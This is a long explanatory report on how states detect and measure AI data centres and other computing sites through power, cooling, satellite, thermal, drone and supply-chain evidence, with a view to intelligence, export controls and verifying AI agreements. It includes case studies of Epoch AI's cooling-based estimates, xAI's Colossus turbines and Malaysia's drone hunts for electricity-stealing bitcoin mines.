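# How governments observe computing infrastructure: satellites, drones, stored software flaws and bulk data

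## What a computing facility reveals, and who wants to know

Governments can learn a good deal about computers they neither own nor visit. They photograph buildings from orbit and from the air, obtain records from power companies and chip sellers, intercept or buy communications data, and break into machines through flaws in their software. Much of their interest is now in artificial intelligence (AI). Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips at once, and that many chips need a building, a power supply and a cooling system large enough for outsiders to notice.

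Researchers in this field use *compute* to mean the processing capacity of computer chips. They mostly mean AI accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, and they usually measure capacity against the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. A *cluster* is a set of chips connected so that they can work on one job. Clusters sit in data centres. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reports that data centres used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in the United States in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total. Its central forecast for 2030 is 11.8%.

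### Inside an AI data centre

The basic unit is the server. Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight H100 chips, two ordinary processors, memory, storage drives and network cards in a case about 36 centimetres high that weighs 130 kilograms. Operators typically stack four to a rack, according to Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications*, and join the racks with cables and switches. The cooling plant, a row of diesel generators for power cuts and a substation connected to the grid surround the computing halls.

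Computing equipment turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. A chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy. Current passing through its billions of tiny switches meets resistance and warms them. The energy that drives the fans also ends up as heat in the air. ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency organisation, therefore treats nearly all the electricity as heat, some of which could warm other buildings. Engineers rate a chip by its "thermal design power", the maximum heat that its cooling must be able to remove. An observer who can estimate a facility's cooling can therefore estimate its power use, and from that the number of chips.

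The power that 10,000 H100s need depends on how much of the site one counts. NVIDIA rates each chip at up to 700 watts and a complete eight-chip server at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI data centres. Its *Methodology* adds 14% for other computing equipment, then multiplies by the site's peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of total power to computing power. The default PUE is 1.2 for large companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators. Epoch AI estimates that sites draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average.

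| What the figure covers | Calculation | Power for 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 10,000 × 700 W | 7 MW |
| Complete servers, at maximum | 1,250 × 10.2 kW | 12.75 MW |
| All computing equipment | × 1.14 | 14.5 MW |
| Whole site, at peak | × 1.2 to 1.4 | 17.4 to 20.3 MW |
| Whole site, on average | × 0.6 to 0.8 | 10.5 to 16.3 MW |

The literature rounds all this to 10 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt per chip, as does *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce AI agreements. The figure is low for H100s at full load, but it fits recent sites better because newer chips do more work per watt.

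To compare sites with different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI adds up the peak number of 8-bit operations per second for all the chips at a site and divides the total by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the peak of a single H100. The result is an upper limit on the site's actual output, since no chip works at its peak all the time. By this measure, the largest known site in late 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of electrical power for computing. In mid-2024 the leading data centres had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The largest sites in Epoch AI's database use roughly 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, before cooling, so 10 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents is a reasonable estimate, within a factor of two.

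A cluster of that size matters because it could pass some proposed limits on AI training within weeks. Proposals for AI agreements often set a *compute threshold*, an amount of compute above which a rule requires declaration or monitoring, or imposes a ban. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found four with strict limits on the total number of operations used to train one model, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If 10,000 H100s ran at a third of their peak speed, an assumption for illustration, they would pass the lowest limit in under two days and 10²⁵ operations in about two and a half weeks. They would take nearly five years to reach the highest limit.

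### Five kinds of trace

A *signature* is a measurable trace that distinguishes a computing site from other buildings. There are five kinds, which differ mainly in who holds the evidence.

Anyone with a camera overhead can see a computing facility's physical traces. Epoch AI recognises a modern AI data centre by cooling units on or around the building, a row of backup generators and a nearby substation. Warehouses and factories seldom have all three. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat from so many chips is difficult to mask.

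The power company has records of a facility's electricity use. Most commercial buildings use more electricity by day than by night, whereas a data centre draws a high and nearly constant load. So do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories that never stop. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, the largest of them up to 500 MW, so a flat load is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove that a site is a data centre.

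Long before a data centre draws any power, it leaves records such as chip orders, customs declarations, bank transfers and building permits. In the United States, a permit for the diesel generators can give their number and capacity, because diesel exhaust falls under air-quality rules. Data centres also need many specialised parts besides chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes suppliers' records among the ways to find an undeclared site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, trust these commercial records more than any search for secret buildings. Few companies make advanced chips, and a state that tracks the chips from the factory does not have to find them later.

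Network traffic is the fourth kind. The chips inside a cluster exchange far more data with each other than the cluster exchanges with the outside world, according to nacicankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. A site that answers users' questions sends out mostly text. If it also trains a model jointly with another site, it must send model updates, which are far larger. The volume of traffic can therefore hint at the kind of work even when encryption hides the content.

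Governments can also learn about a facility from people who know of it, such as builders, technicians, contractors and neighbours. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these people to be less help as sites shrink, since a small facility employs few people and attracts little notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, however, argues that whistleblower programmes could work even if a developer split its machines among fairly small clusters. Both can be right, because one insider may know about every site but may not come forward.

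### One cluster, several sites, many owners

The value of each trace depends on how the machines are arranged. One large cluster in one place leaves all five at full strength.

An owner can also run a single job on machines at several sites, a form of *distributed computing*. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in this technique to let many data centres act as one, and they give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could take part in a large training run. Each such site would need about 5 MW, and its buildings would stand out less. But one owner still buys all the chips and employs all the staff, and the sites must exchange far more data than they would if each worked alone.

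In *decentralised training*, many owners contribute machines over the internet to train one model. There may be no large building, unusual electricity bill or bulk purchase, so an observer has to rely mainly on network traffic and the participants.

Epoch AI uses "data centre" for buildings that are near each other, as a rule of thumb within 10 kilometres, and share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings need not be networked, so the term does not show how the computers are connected. One data centre can hold several clusters, and one training job can span several data centres.

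### Four questions, and two ways to be wrong

An observer may want to know whether a given place has a computing facility, how large it is, who uses it, or what it is running. Each question is usually harder to answer than the one before.

Even learning that a facility exists depends only partly on imagery. Epoch AI finds most of its sites through company announcements, news reports and existing databases, and uses satellite images mainly to locate them precisely and measure them. It estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%, so even an organisation that studies the subject full-time cannot say whether it has found a third of the total or three quarters. A government has sources that Epoch AI lacks, but it also has to find facilities whose owners do not announce anything.

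A facility's size is easier to estimate once its location is known. Epoch AI estimates a site's computing power from its cooling equipment and other evidence, and expects the estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five.

Images rarely show who uses the machines. In Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. That arrangement is public, but many others are secret, and one building can serve several customers.

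The hardest thing to determine is what the machines are running, which Scher and Thiergart treat as a separate problem from finding them. Electricity use is one clue. In their model for 2030, Smith and colleagues assume that servers training a model work at 80% of their capacity and servers answering users at only 20%. This clue may be enough when the operator has no reason to deceive anyone, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify work by power draw alone if a state had reason to hide it. They consider it especially promising to limit how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, so that the group can still answer users but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the machines to do this, so they would need the cooperation of the state they are checking.

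Any of these judgments can be wrong in two ways. A watcher can raise an alarm over something harmless, such as a cold store mistaken for a data centre (a *false positive*), or miss a real facility (a *false negative*). Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed four below 10 MW. They caution that their estimate of what satellites can detect rests on this single analysis.

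False positives become the larger problem when the search is wide. Suppose a test wrongly flags one ordinary building in a hundred, and an agency applies it to 100,000 buildings, ten of which contain a hidden data centre. The agency gets about 1,000 false alarms and finds at most ten data centres. A stricter test would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the data centres, so agencies use a quick method to list candidates and a different, slower one to check them.

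### Why states look

States watch compute for four main reasons, and they can tolerate different errors in each.

The most familiar reason to observe a computing facility is to gather intelligence on rivals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* links this monitoring to competition between the United States and China over an industry that affects both economic growth and military strength. Private analysts publish similar work. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* series, for example, includes a 2026 report on what Huawei's data centre at Horinger reveals about China's shortage of compute. A rough estimate is often enough, since one that is 40% out still distinguishes a leader from a laggard. Data centres are also targets for espionage. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that American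 and Chinese companies now lease space in the same buildings, close enough to plant a device.

To enforce export controls, governments need to know who is actually using particular chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips abroad, and its officials want to know whether a chip reached the buyer named on the licence. Wasil and colleagues point to the State Department's Blue Lantern programme for arms exports as an existing model for such checks. Under that programme, officials examine transactions before they grant a licence and again after delivery.

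The third reason, verifying AI agreements, is still largely at the proposal stage. Wasil and colleagues distinguish two violations that a treaty's monitors would have to detect: a data centre that breaks the rules, and a forbidden training run inside a known data centre. The first involves *hidden capacity*, meaning chips or facilities unknown to the monitoring authority. Koopmanschap and Barten set a strict test for success, which is that no facility above the threshold remains unknown. Missing one large facility could defeat the agreement, whereas a false positive leads to an inspection and some ill will.

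Criminal and emergency investigations begin with an event or a suspicion and work back to a machine and the person using it. Investigators often already know which facility is involved, and a government can demand records within its own borders. Shah and Feldman write that in 2024 American officials shut down a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming because its owner and location, far more than its size, made them fear surveillance.

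Abroad, a government usually has no such power to demand records and no right to enter facilities. It can still use *national technical means*, which are a state's own sensors and intelligence methods, used without the watched state's cooperation. The idea comes from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) describes how, under some treaties, Washington and Moscow checked each other's weapons only with satellites and presumably spies. Under others, such as the INF Treaty and START, they also declared the numbers and locations of their weapons and admitted inspectors. Baker knows of no major failure in the strongest systems. An earlier inspection system, meant to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite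 it. Wasil and colleagues apply the term to AI and widen it to include whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence. Remote sensing is still the clearest example, because a satellite needs no one's permission to pass overhead, though they add that a treaty could help by binding states not to interfere with it.

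## What satellites can see of a data centre

A satellite's sensor determines what it can show of a data centre. Optical cameras record reflected sunlight, thermal infrared cameras record the heat that objects give off, and radar sensors send out microwaves and record the echoes. None of these can see through a roof, so an analyst has to infer what is inside from the equipment outside or from pictures taken before the roof went on.

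### Light, heat and radar

The resolution of an image is the length on the ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10-metre pixels, which show cleared land and large buildings. The Federation of American Scientists says analysts need pixels of 50 centimetres or less to recognise a data centre's equipment. Epoch AI uses images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on cooling units. A large cooling-tower fan, 5.5 metres wide, is about 18 pixels across in a 30-centimetre image but smaller than one pixel in a Sentinel-2 image.

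Revisit time is the interval between two chances to photograph the same place. Sentinel-2 returns about every five days, and the American company Planet Labs photographs most of the world's land almost daily with pixels of about three metres. Sharper cameras cover a narrower strip of ground, so a customer who wants a recent close-up usually has to order one. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, one set of images covering Texas would cost about $10 million. Analysts therefore search with free images and pay for sharp ones only when they have a site to measure.

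Cloud, smoke and darkness block an optical camera's view. This matters little for monitoring construction, which is slow. A satellite that passes every five days can take 73 pictures a year, and if cloud spoils two out of three, about 24 are usable. Blocked views matter more in places that are nearly always cloudy, or when the analyst needs to know what happened on a particular day.

Thermal cameras work at night because they detect the infrared radiation that warm objects give off. Their pictures are coarser than those taken in visible light because this radiation has a longer wavelength. The finest detail that a perfect telescope can separate is about 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the mirror. From 500 kilometres up, a one-metre mirror can separate points 30 centimetres apart in green light. At a wavelength of 10 micrometres, near the peak of the radiation from objects at everyday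 temperatures, the points must be six metres apart. The free thermal images from the American Landsat satellites have a resolution of about 100 metres, so a data centre covers only a handful of pixels. The best commercial resolution is 3.5 metres, from a satellite that the British company SatVu launched in March 2026. Thick cloud blocks thermal radiation as well as light.

Radar satellites can see through cloud and in the dark because they send out their own signal. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes that a satellite collects along its path, which gives an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. Commercial systems now resolve details well under a metre. Steel frames and transformers return strong echoes, so comparing radar images from two dates can reveal new construction even where cloud is constant. But radar images are harder to interpret than photographs, and tall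 structures appear to lean towards the sensor. The Federation of American Scientists mentions radar only as a subject for later research. Most of the public evidence on data centres comes from optical images.

These figures describe civilian and commercial satellites. Governments keep the performance of their military satellites secret, including the United States and also China, which discloses little about its Yaogan series, regarded by foreign analysts as military. The formula above gives a rough limit on the detail such satellites can capture. In perfect air, a mirror 2.4 metres wide, the size of the Hubble Space Telescope's, could separate details about six centimetres apart from a height of 250 kilometres. Such a picture would make fans easier to count, but it still wouldn't show anything under the roof. A government's greater advantage may be that it can look at more places more often.

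According to FlightGlobal, an aviation magazine, Washington released commercial images of Russian troops near Ukraine in late 2021 and early 2022 because pictures from its own spy satellites could have revealed what those satellites can do. A state that accused another of hiding a data centre would face the same difficulty and could also publish commercial images as evidence. But commercial images would not replace its own sensors. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally.

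### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI has published the most detailed method for estimating a data centre's computing capacity from images. The work usually starts with a lead from a source other than the images. The *New York Times*, for example, alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. Epoch AI's researchers searched Madison County for freshly cleared land, found large buildings there, and recognised the design from an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. They sometimes find one company's site while looking for another's, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft buildings during a search for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio.

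Once researchers have the location, they work out what kind of cooling the site uses and count the units. A *cooling tower* gets rid of heat by evaporating water and has a few very large fans. An *air-cooled chiller* is a long box with many small fans, 24 per unit at OpenAI and Oracle's site in Abilene. Mistaking one type for another can make the estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to what turned out to be air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

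Epoch AI then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. It collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models that predict a unit's capacity from its type, the number and width of its fans, and its floor space. Multiplying this capacity by the number of units gives the building's total cooling capacity. Lights and power supplies also produce heat, so the researchers divide by a "cooling overhead" to find the power used by the computing equipment alone.

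One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity of the building, from the model | 7 towers × about 30.1 MW | 210.5 MW |
| The same capacity, from a permit | 144,480 gallons of water a minute ÷ 3 × 4,396 W | 211.7 MW |
| Power for the building's computing equipment | 210.5 MW ÷ (1 to 1.2) | 175 to 210 MW |
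| Range if the model is wrong by a factor of two | cooling capacity ÷ 2 to × 2 | 105 to 421 MW |

The permit calculation uses the industry's standard conversion from water flow to heat, and the two results differ by less than 1%. The third row follows from Epoch AI's statement that cooling capacity lies between the power for computing and the total power for the site. At the default PUE for Google, the total is 1.2 times the power for computing.

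The factor-of-two uncertainty comes mainly from fan speed. A photograph shows how many fans a tower has but not how fast they turn, and the same tower removes much more heat at one setting than at another. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's original warning that actual capacity could be anywhere from half to double the estimate, depending on the model's assumed fan speed. The errors have been smaller in practice. Epoch AI's estimates were very close in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had another figure to compare with, such as a known number of chips, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But it had adjusted the model partly to fit those figures, so the match is weaker evidence than a test on new sites would be.

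More sources narrow the range. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power of each building at Abilene, some based on cooling or chips and others on direct reports. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Estimating the number of chips from a site's power requires a guess about which chips the building contains. If the owner has not announced the model, Epoch AI looks at which chips the company was acquiring about three months before the building opened. It divides the electrical power available for computing by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. The Omaha site as a whole had 237 MW for computing in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. If Google had filled it with Nvidia H100s, which need about 1.45 kilowatts each on this basis, the site would hold about 163,000 of them. Google uses several generations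 of its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Epoch AI puts the site's total at 199,000 H100-equivalents.

An observer who measured a site's power perfectly but mistook new chips for old ones could make a larger error in estimating compute than the factor of two from fan speed. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site's power to increase by two thirds, to 395 MW, in the third quarter of 2028. It expects compute to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents, about four and a half times as much, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Each megawatt would then support about 2.7 times as much compute as in 2026.

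The cooling model does not work for some buildings. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI accelerators. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building. An analyst who knows only American sites might also miss the substation at a Chinese one, because a rectangular building often covers it.

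The method has covered a growing share of the world's AI compute. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that its map included 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered. The map covered 75 sites by August 2026, and by 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%. The rest is not necessarily secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on very large sites that opened in 2024 or later. It acknowledges that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

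### Checking what companies announce

Two case studies by the Federation of American Scientists compared satellite imagery with public statements. The first site was in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where Khazna Data Centers planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed the outline of the site and disturbed soil, so the announcement was accurate.

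Satellite images cast doubt on a later announcement by Khazna. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. The work could have advanced in the 18 days between, but later images make the claim hard to believe. Workers were still laying concrete in May and June, and what appear to be steel frames were only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, according to the study. The schedule also slipped. Khazna first promised that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025, and later said the first phase would end in December 2026.

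Images taken during construction can also show parts of a data hall that the roof later hides. The layout of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the hall will hold. An analyst who starts watching after the roof is on has to find an earlier image in an archive, if one exists.

The other site was Colossus, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI built in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacity of two of its substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third looked about the same size as the larger one, which suggested another 150 MW, and a later statement from the utility supported that estimate. For this site, comparing substations worked better than modelling the cooling equipment, which gave a much wider range of about 200 to 500 MW, around a published capacity of 300 MW.

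In 2024 xAI was in line for permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. The Federation of American Scientists describes this as a clear violation. After public complaints xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and by July it had received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. The photographs gave residents a count that did not depend on the company, but whether each turbine needed a permit is a legal question that photographs cannot settle.

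Both cases concern large sites whose locations were already public, and a trained image analyst interpreted the pictures. They are good evidence that analysts can use imagery to check a claim about a known building. In late 2024, before this work, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about power consumption or the number and type of chips. The case studies answer part of that objection, since they produced a rough power figure for Colossus. Heim and Pilz's point about chips still holds, because every chip estimate relies on information from outside the images.

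### Whether the machines are on

A finished data centre looks much the same from above whether its computers are busy or idle. Cars in the car park show little more than that staff are present. Heat is more informative, because the cooling equipment gives off more heat when the computers are busier.

SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The image shows temperature differences between rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, which SatVu claims reveal which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. This is plausible, since a chiller that is removing heat should be warmer than one that is switched off. But in its announcement, SatVu does not check the claim against electricity records or an account from the operator, or convert the heat into megawatts.

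The image was probably about two years old when SatVu released it in December 2025, although the company also described it as showing activity in near real time. SatVu's first satellite had failed in December 2023, and it did not launch its second until March 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, reports the company's statement that a future group of satellites could photograph a site up to 20 times a day. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises oversight that works "24/7, regardless of weather", but a thermal camera in orbit cannot see through thick cloud.

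Frequent images would still be valuable. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre may stand out because it stays within a narrow range of temperatures all day, while an ordinary building warms and cools. Most imaging satellites pass over a given place at the same local time on each visit, so one satellite would always measure the same point in the daily cycle. Several satellites passing at different hours could follow the whole cycle, and might also show when an operator switches on a new hall.

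Thermal images can also show that a data centre has missed its opening date. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures*, a company's account of a drone survey, describes a 50 MW unit with a reported start date of October 2025. All the cooling equipment installed on its roof was cold.

Exhaust is another sign of activity at sites that burn their own gas. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) used repeated scans to measure air pollution around Southaven, Mississippi, where turbines supplied an AI data centre. As a check, the researchers applied the same analysis to 15 other cities. Southaven showed the largest increase in both seasons they examined, and its late-summer increase was 8.3 times the largest change in any other city. But the method only works for very large sources. During the first eight months, the turbines' capacity stayed below 700 MW, and their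 estimated emissions of 19 to 120 kilograms an hour were near or below the detection threshold of about 101 kilograms an hour. The increase became detectable only after the operator began to expand the fleet in spring. A data centre that takes its electricity from the grid would produce no such plume on site.

### Searching without an address

An observer looking for a hidden data centre would have to search whole regions, because no public announcement would give its location. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that optical images are suited to this, since the buildings may be too generic to recognise. It describes automatic detection as mostly conceptual for now.

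Researchers who study data centres for other purposes also tend to start from a list, as in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) (Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption study).

The researchers took addresses from commercial records, matched them to building outlines on a public map, and then used satellite and aerial images only to confirm that each building could reasonably be a data centre. They warn that the images can be out of date and that an address may lead to the wrong building on a campus.

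The main evidence that a wider search could work is Joshua Clymer's program, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten give the capacities of those four as 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, so the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. The program could start to fail anywhere in that range or slightly above it, so 10 MW is a cautious round number, not a measured limit.

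One reason to expect a change near that size is that large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of the rest. A row of large towers beside a small building is therefore a good reason to look closer. Below the 5 to 10 MW range, the cooling equipment looks increasingly like ordinary air conditioning.

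The success rate doesn't measure false alarms, and Koopmanschap and Barten give no figure for them. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so if the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have about 6,000 false alarms to check, which a government could manage. If it wrongly flagged one in twenty, they would have 300,000. The program's perfect score above 10 MW is therefore compatible with the Federation of American Scientists' doubts, because a program may recognise every large data centre it is shown and still flag too many other buildings to be practical.

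A hidden site may also lack the features that the program looks for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that satellite and infrared images are likely to help most when inspectors can visit suspicious sites, and that underwater data centres would be hard to detect with these methods.

### What the outside of a building leaves open

Even a perfect measurement of power does not show that a site runs AI. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and may have trouble telling data centres from other industrial buildings. The chillers and transformers in the Rockdale image, for example, belong to a bitcoin mine. Very dense cooling makes AI more likely, but it does not rule out other heavy computing.

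Additional data can help identify which data centres run AI. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) trained a model on public information about data centres' infrastructure to pick out those likely to run AI. The researchers lacked reliable negative examples, as any monitoring agency would, because a site with no evidence of AI might still run it. They therefore used a technique that learns from confirmed cases and treats the rest as unknown. When they tested the model on companies it had not seen, the sites it selected were more likely than average to have evidence of AI. They describe the model as a screen rather than a classifier that settles whether a site runs AI.

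Ownership and use are harder still to infer from satellite images. In a *colocation* facility, several companies rent racks in one building and share its power and cooling. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that such facilities make up more than 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. All the tenants' heat leaves through the same chillers, so a thermal image cannot distinguish one company's machines from another's. Even where one company owns all the chips, it can be unclear who uses them. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative.

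Heat, like power draw, is a poor guide to what the machines compute. A chip training a dangerous model warms the air as much as one simulating the weather at the same load. To learn what the chips are doing, an observer needs access to the machines, their traffic or the people who use them.

### Who can stop the sale of images

Much of this evidence depends on a commercial market that governments can restrict. American companies need a licence to operate imaging satellites, which can carry conditions. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment of 1996 prevented them from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from other commercial sources. The limit was two metres for years, until the government relaxed it to 40 centimetres in 2020 because foreign companies already sold images that sharp. A government can also buy exclusive rights to images, as the United States did in late 2001 for images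 of Afghanistan from the commercial satellite Ikonos.

A dispute in early 2026 tested how much control remains. MizarVision, a company in Shanghai, posted images of American aircraft and ships in and around the Middle East as the United States prepared to attack Iran. On 27 February, about a day before the attack began, it reported F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base. It also tracked two aircraft carriers. Iran later struck several of the places shown, but FlightGlobal found it unclear whether Iran had used the images.

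MizarVision owns no satellites and does not say where it gets its pictures. One possible source is Jilin-1, a group of Chinese commercial satellites, but some observers doubt its images are sharp enough. A Chinese research group, the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative, says most of the original images came from American and European companies. Vantor, one of the largest American suppliers, told FlightGlobal that it sells nothing to Chinese entities.

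Either way, government control was limited. If the images came from Jilin-1, the US government had no licence to revoke. If they came from Western companies, they reached MizarVision through resellers or other customers, even though at least one supplier had a policy against such sales. The case shows that a state cannot count on restrictions to keep even its own forces out of view, but not that restrictions always fail, since nobody knows what MizarVision could have obtained without them.

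Governments now have a military reason to restrict images of data centres as well. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. Restrictions would protect data centres less than they protect ships. Delaying a picture of an aircraft carrier by a few days can make it useless because the ship has moved, but a data centre stays in place for years and older images of it remain in archives. Thermal images are easier to restrict because few companies sell them at a useful resolution, and old ones do not show whether a site is running today.

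## What drones, aircraft and ground sensors add

An aircraft can photograph a building from a hundred metres away, from the side and at any hour. Ground sensors can pick up noise and vibration that cameras don't record. Both have to be near the building, so the observer must either get permission to operate there or do so without permission.

On a single surveillance flight, one crew sends one aircraft to take pictures of a known place. A *drone network* is many drones directed from one centre, often launched from fixed docks where they recharge. It can return to the same building every night and reveal changes that a single flight would miss. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones from fixed launch sites to emergency calls since 2018. The private groups that examined xAI's power plants near Memphis used single flights. Malaysia's search for illegal bitcoin mines is closer to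 a network, because drones there sweep whole rows of shops and houses.

### The view from a hundred metres

A drone camera's resolution, the width of ground each pixel covers, is the pixel's width on the sensor multiplied by the drone's height and divided by the lens's focal length. A small thermal camera may have pixels 12 micrometres wide and a 12-millimetre lens. From 100 metres up, each pixel covers 10 centimetres, compared with 3.5 metres for the best commercial thermal satellite. A cooling-tower fan 5.5 metres wide is 55 pixels across in the drone's image and fewer than two in the satellite's. Visible-light cameras have smaller pixels and can record details two or three centimetres across from the same height.

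A low-flying aircraft can also image a building's walls, where the vents may be if there is nothing on the roof. Repeated thermal passes help distinguish heat from machines from heat from the sun, because a wall warmed by the afternoon sun cools overnight, while the wall of a busy computer room stays warm until morning.

Koopmanschap and Barten agree that close, angled views resolve some of the ambiguity at smaller sites, but point out that an aircraft still sees only the outside of a building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a computing site has the same kind of chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 100, it fits in a 12-metre container and needs only the packaged air conditioning that 43% of American commercial buildings have, so a sharper image of its cooling equipment would not identify it as a computing site.

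A drone flying low also covers ground slowly. If the thermal camera described above is 640 pixels wide, it covers a strip 64 metres wide. At 10 metres a second, the drone surveys about 2.3 square kilometres an hour. Ten drones, each in the air half the time, could cover a city of 100 square kilometres in about nine hours, or one night. A single drone would need about 300,000 hours of flight to cover Texas. Crewed aircraft cover more ground because they fly higher and faster, but they capture less detail. People on the ground may also notice either kind of aircraft, which makes secret observation difficult.

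### Malaysia's search for bitcoin mines

Bitcoin miners compete to earn new coins by running specialised machines day and night. Mining is legal in Malaysia if the operator pays taxes and obtains electricity properly, but many miners bypass their electricity meters. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025), an article by Bloomberg, describes drones that detect unexpected heat over shops and abandoned houses while police carry handheld sensors below. Some miners try to mask the heat and noise. Residents have complained of strange bird calls, and officers have found recordings playing to cover the sound of machines.

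Bloomberg describes the handheld devices as sensors that detect irregular power use. But according to a press report published by TNB, the state-owned power company, Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof told parliament that they were thermal devices which, like the drones, detect excess heat at premises already under suspicion. If he is right, much of the thermal work confirms leads that came from other sources.

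Fadillah said in November 2025 that TNB had found 14,489 premises between 2020 and 2025 and lost 5.14 billion ringgit (about $1.2 billion) to electricity theft, most of it linked to mining. The Star's *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025) adds that these discoveries led to only 77 formal investigations. Finding the machines did not reliably identify their owner, since in 85 cases the person named on the electricity account was a victim whose identity had been stolen or misused.

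The police figures cover a different period, from 2022 to May 2026. In that time the authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids, about 25 a raid, and arrested 629 people, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). None of these totals separates the sites found by drones from those found through electricity meters, informers or neighbours.

In July 2026 police in the state of Johor seized 71 machines from three houses and a shop-house. Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026) credits intelligence gathering by police and TNB, and does not mention drones. The group had operated for about a month and had taken electricity worth 67,502 ringgit. At an assumed price of half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the four buildings together drew about 185 kilowatts, or 46 each, enough to run roughly 46 H100s per building.

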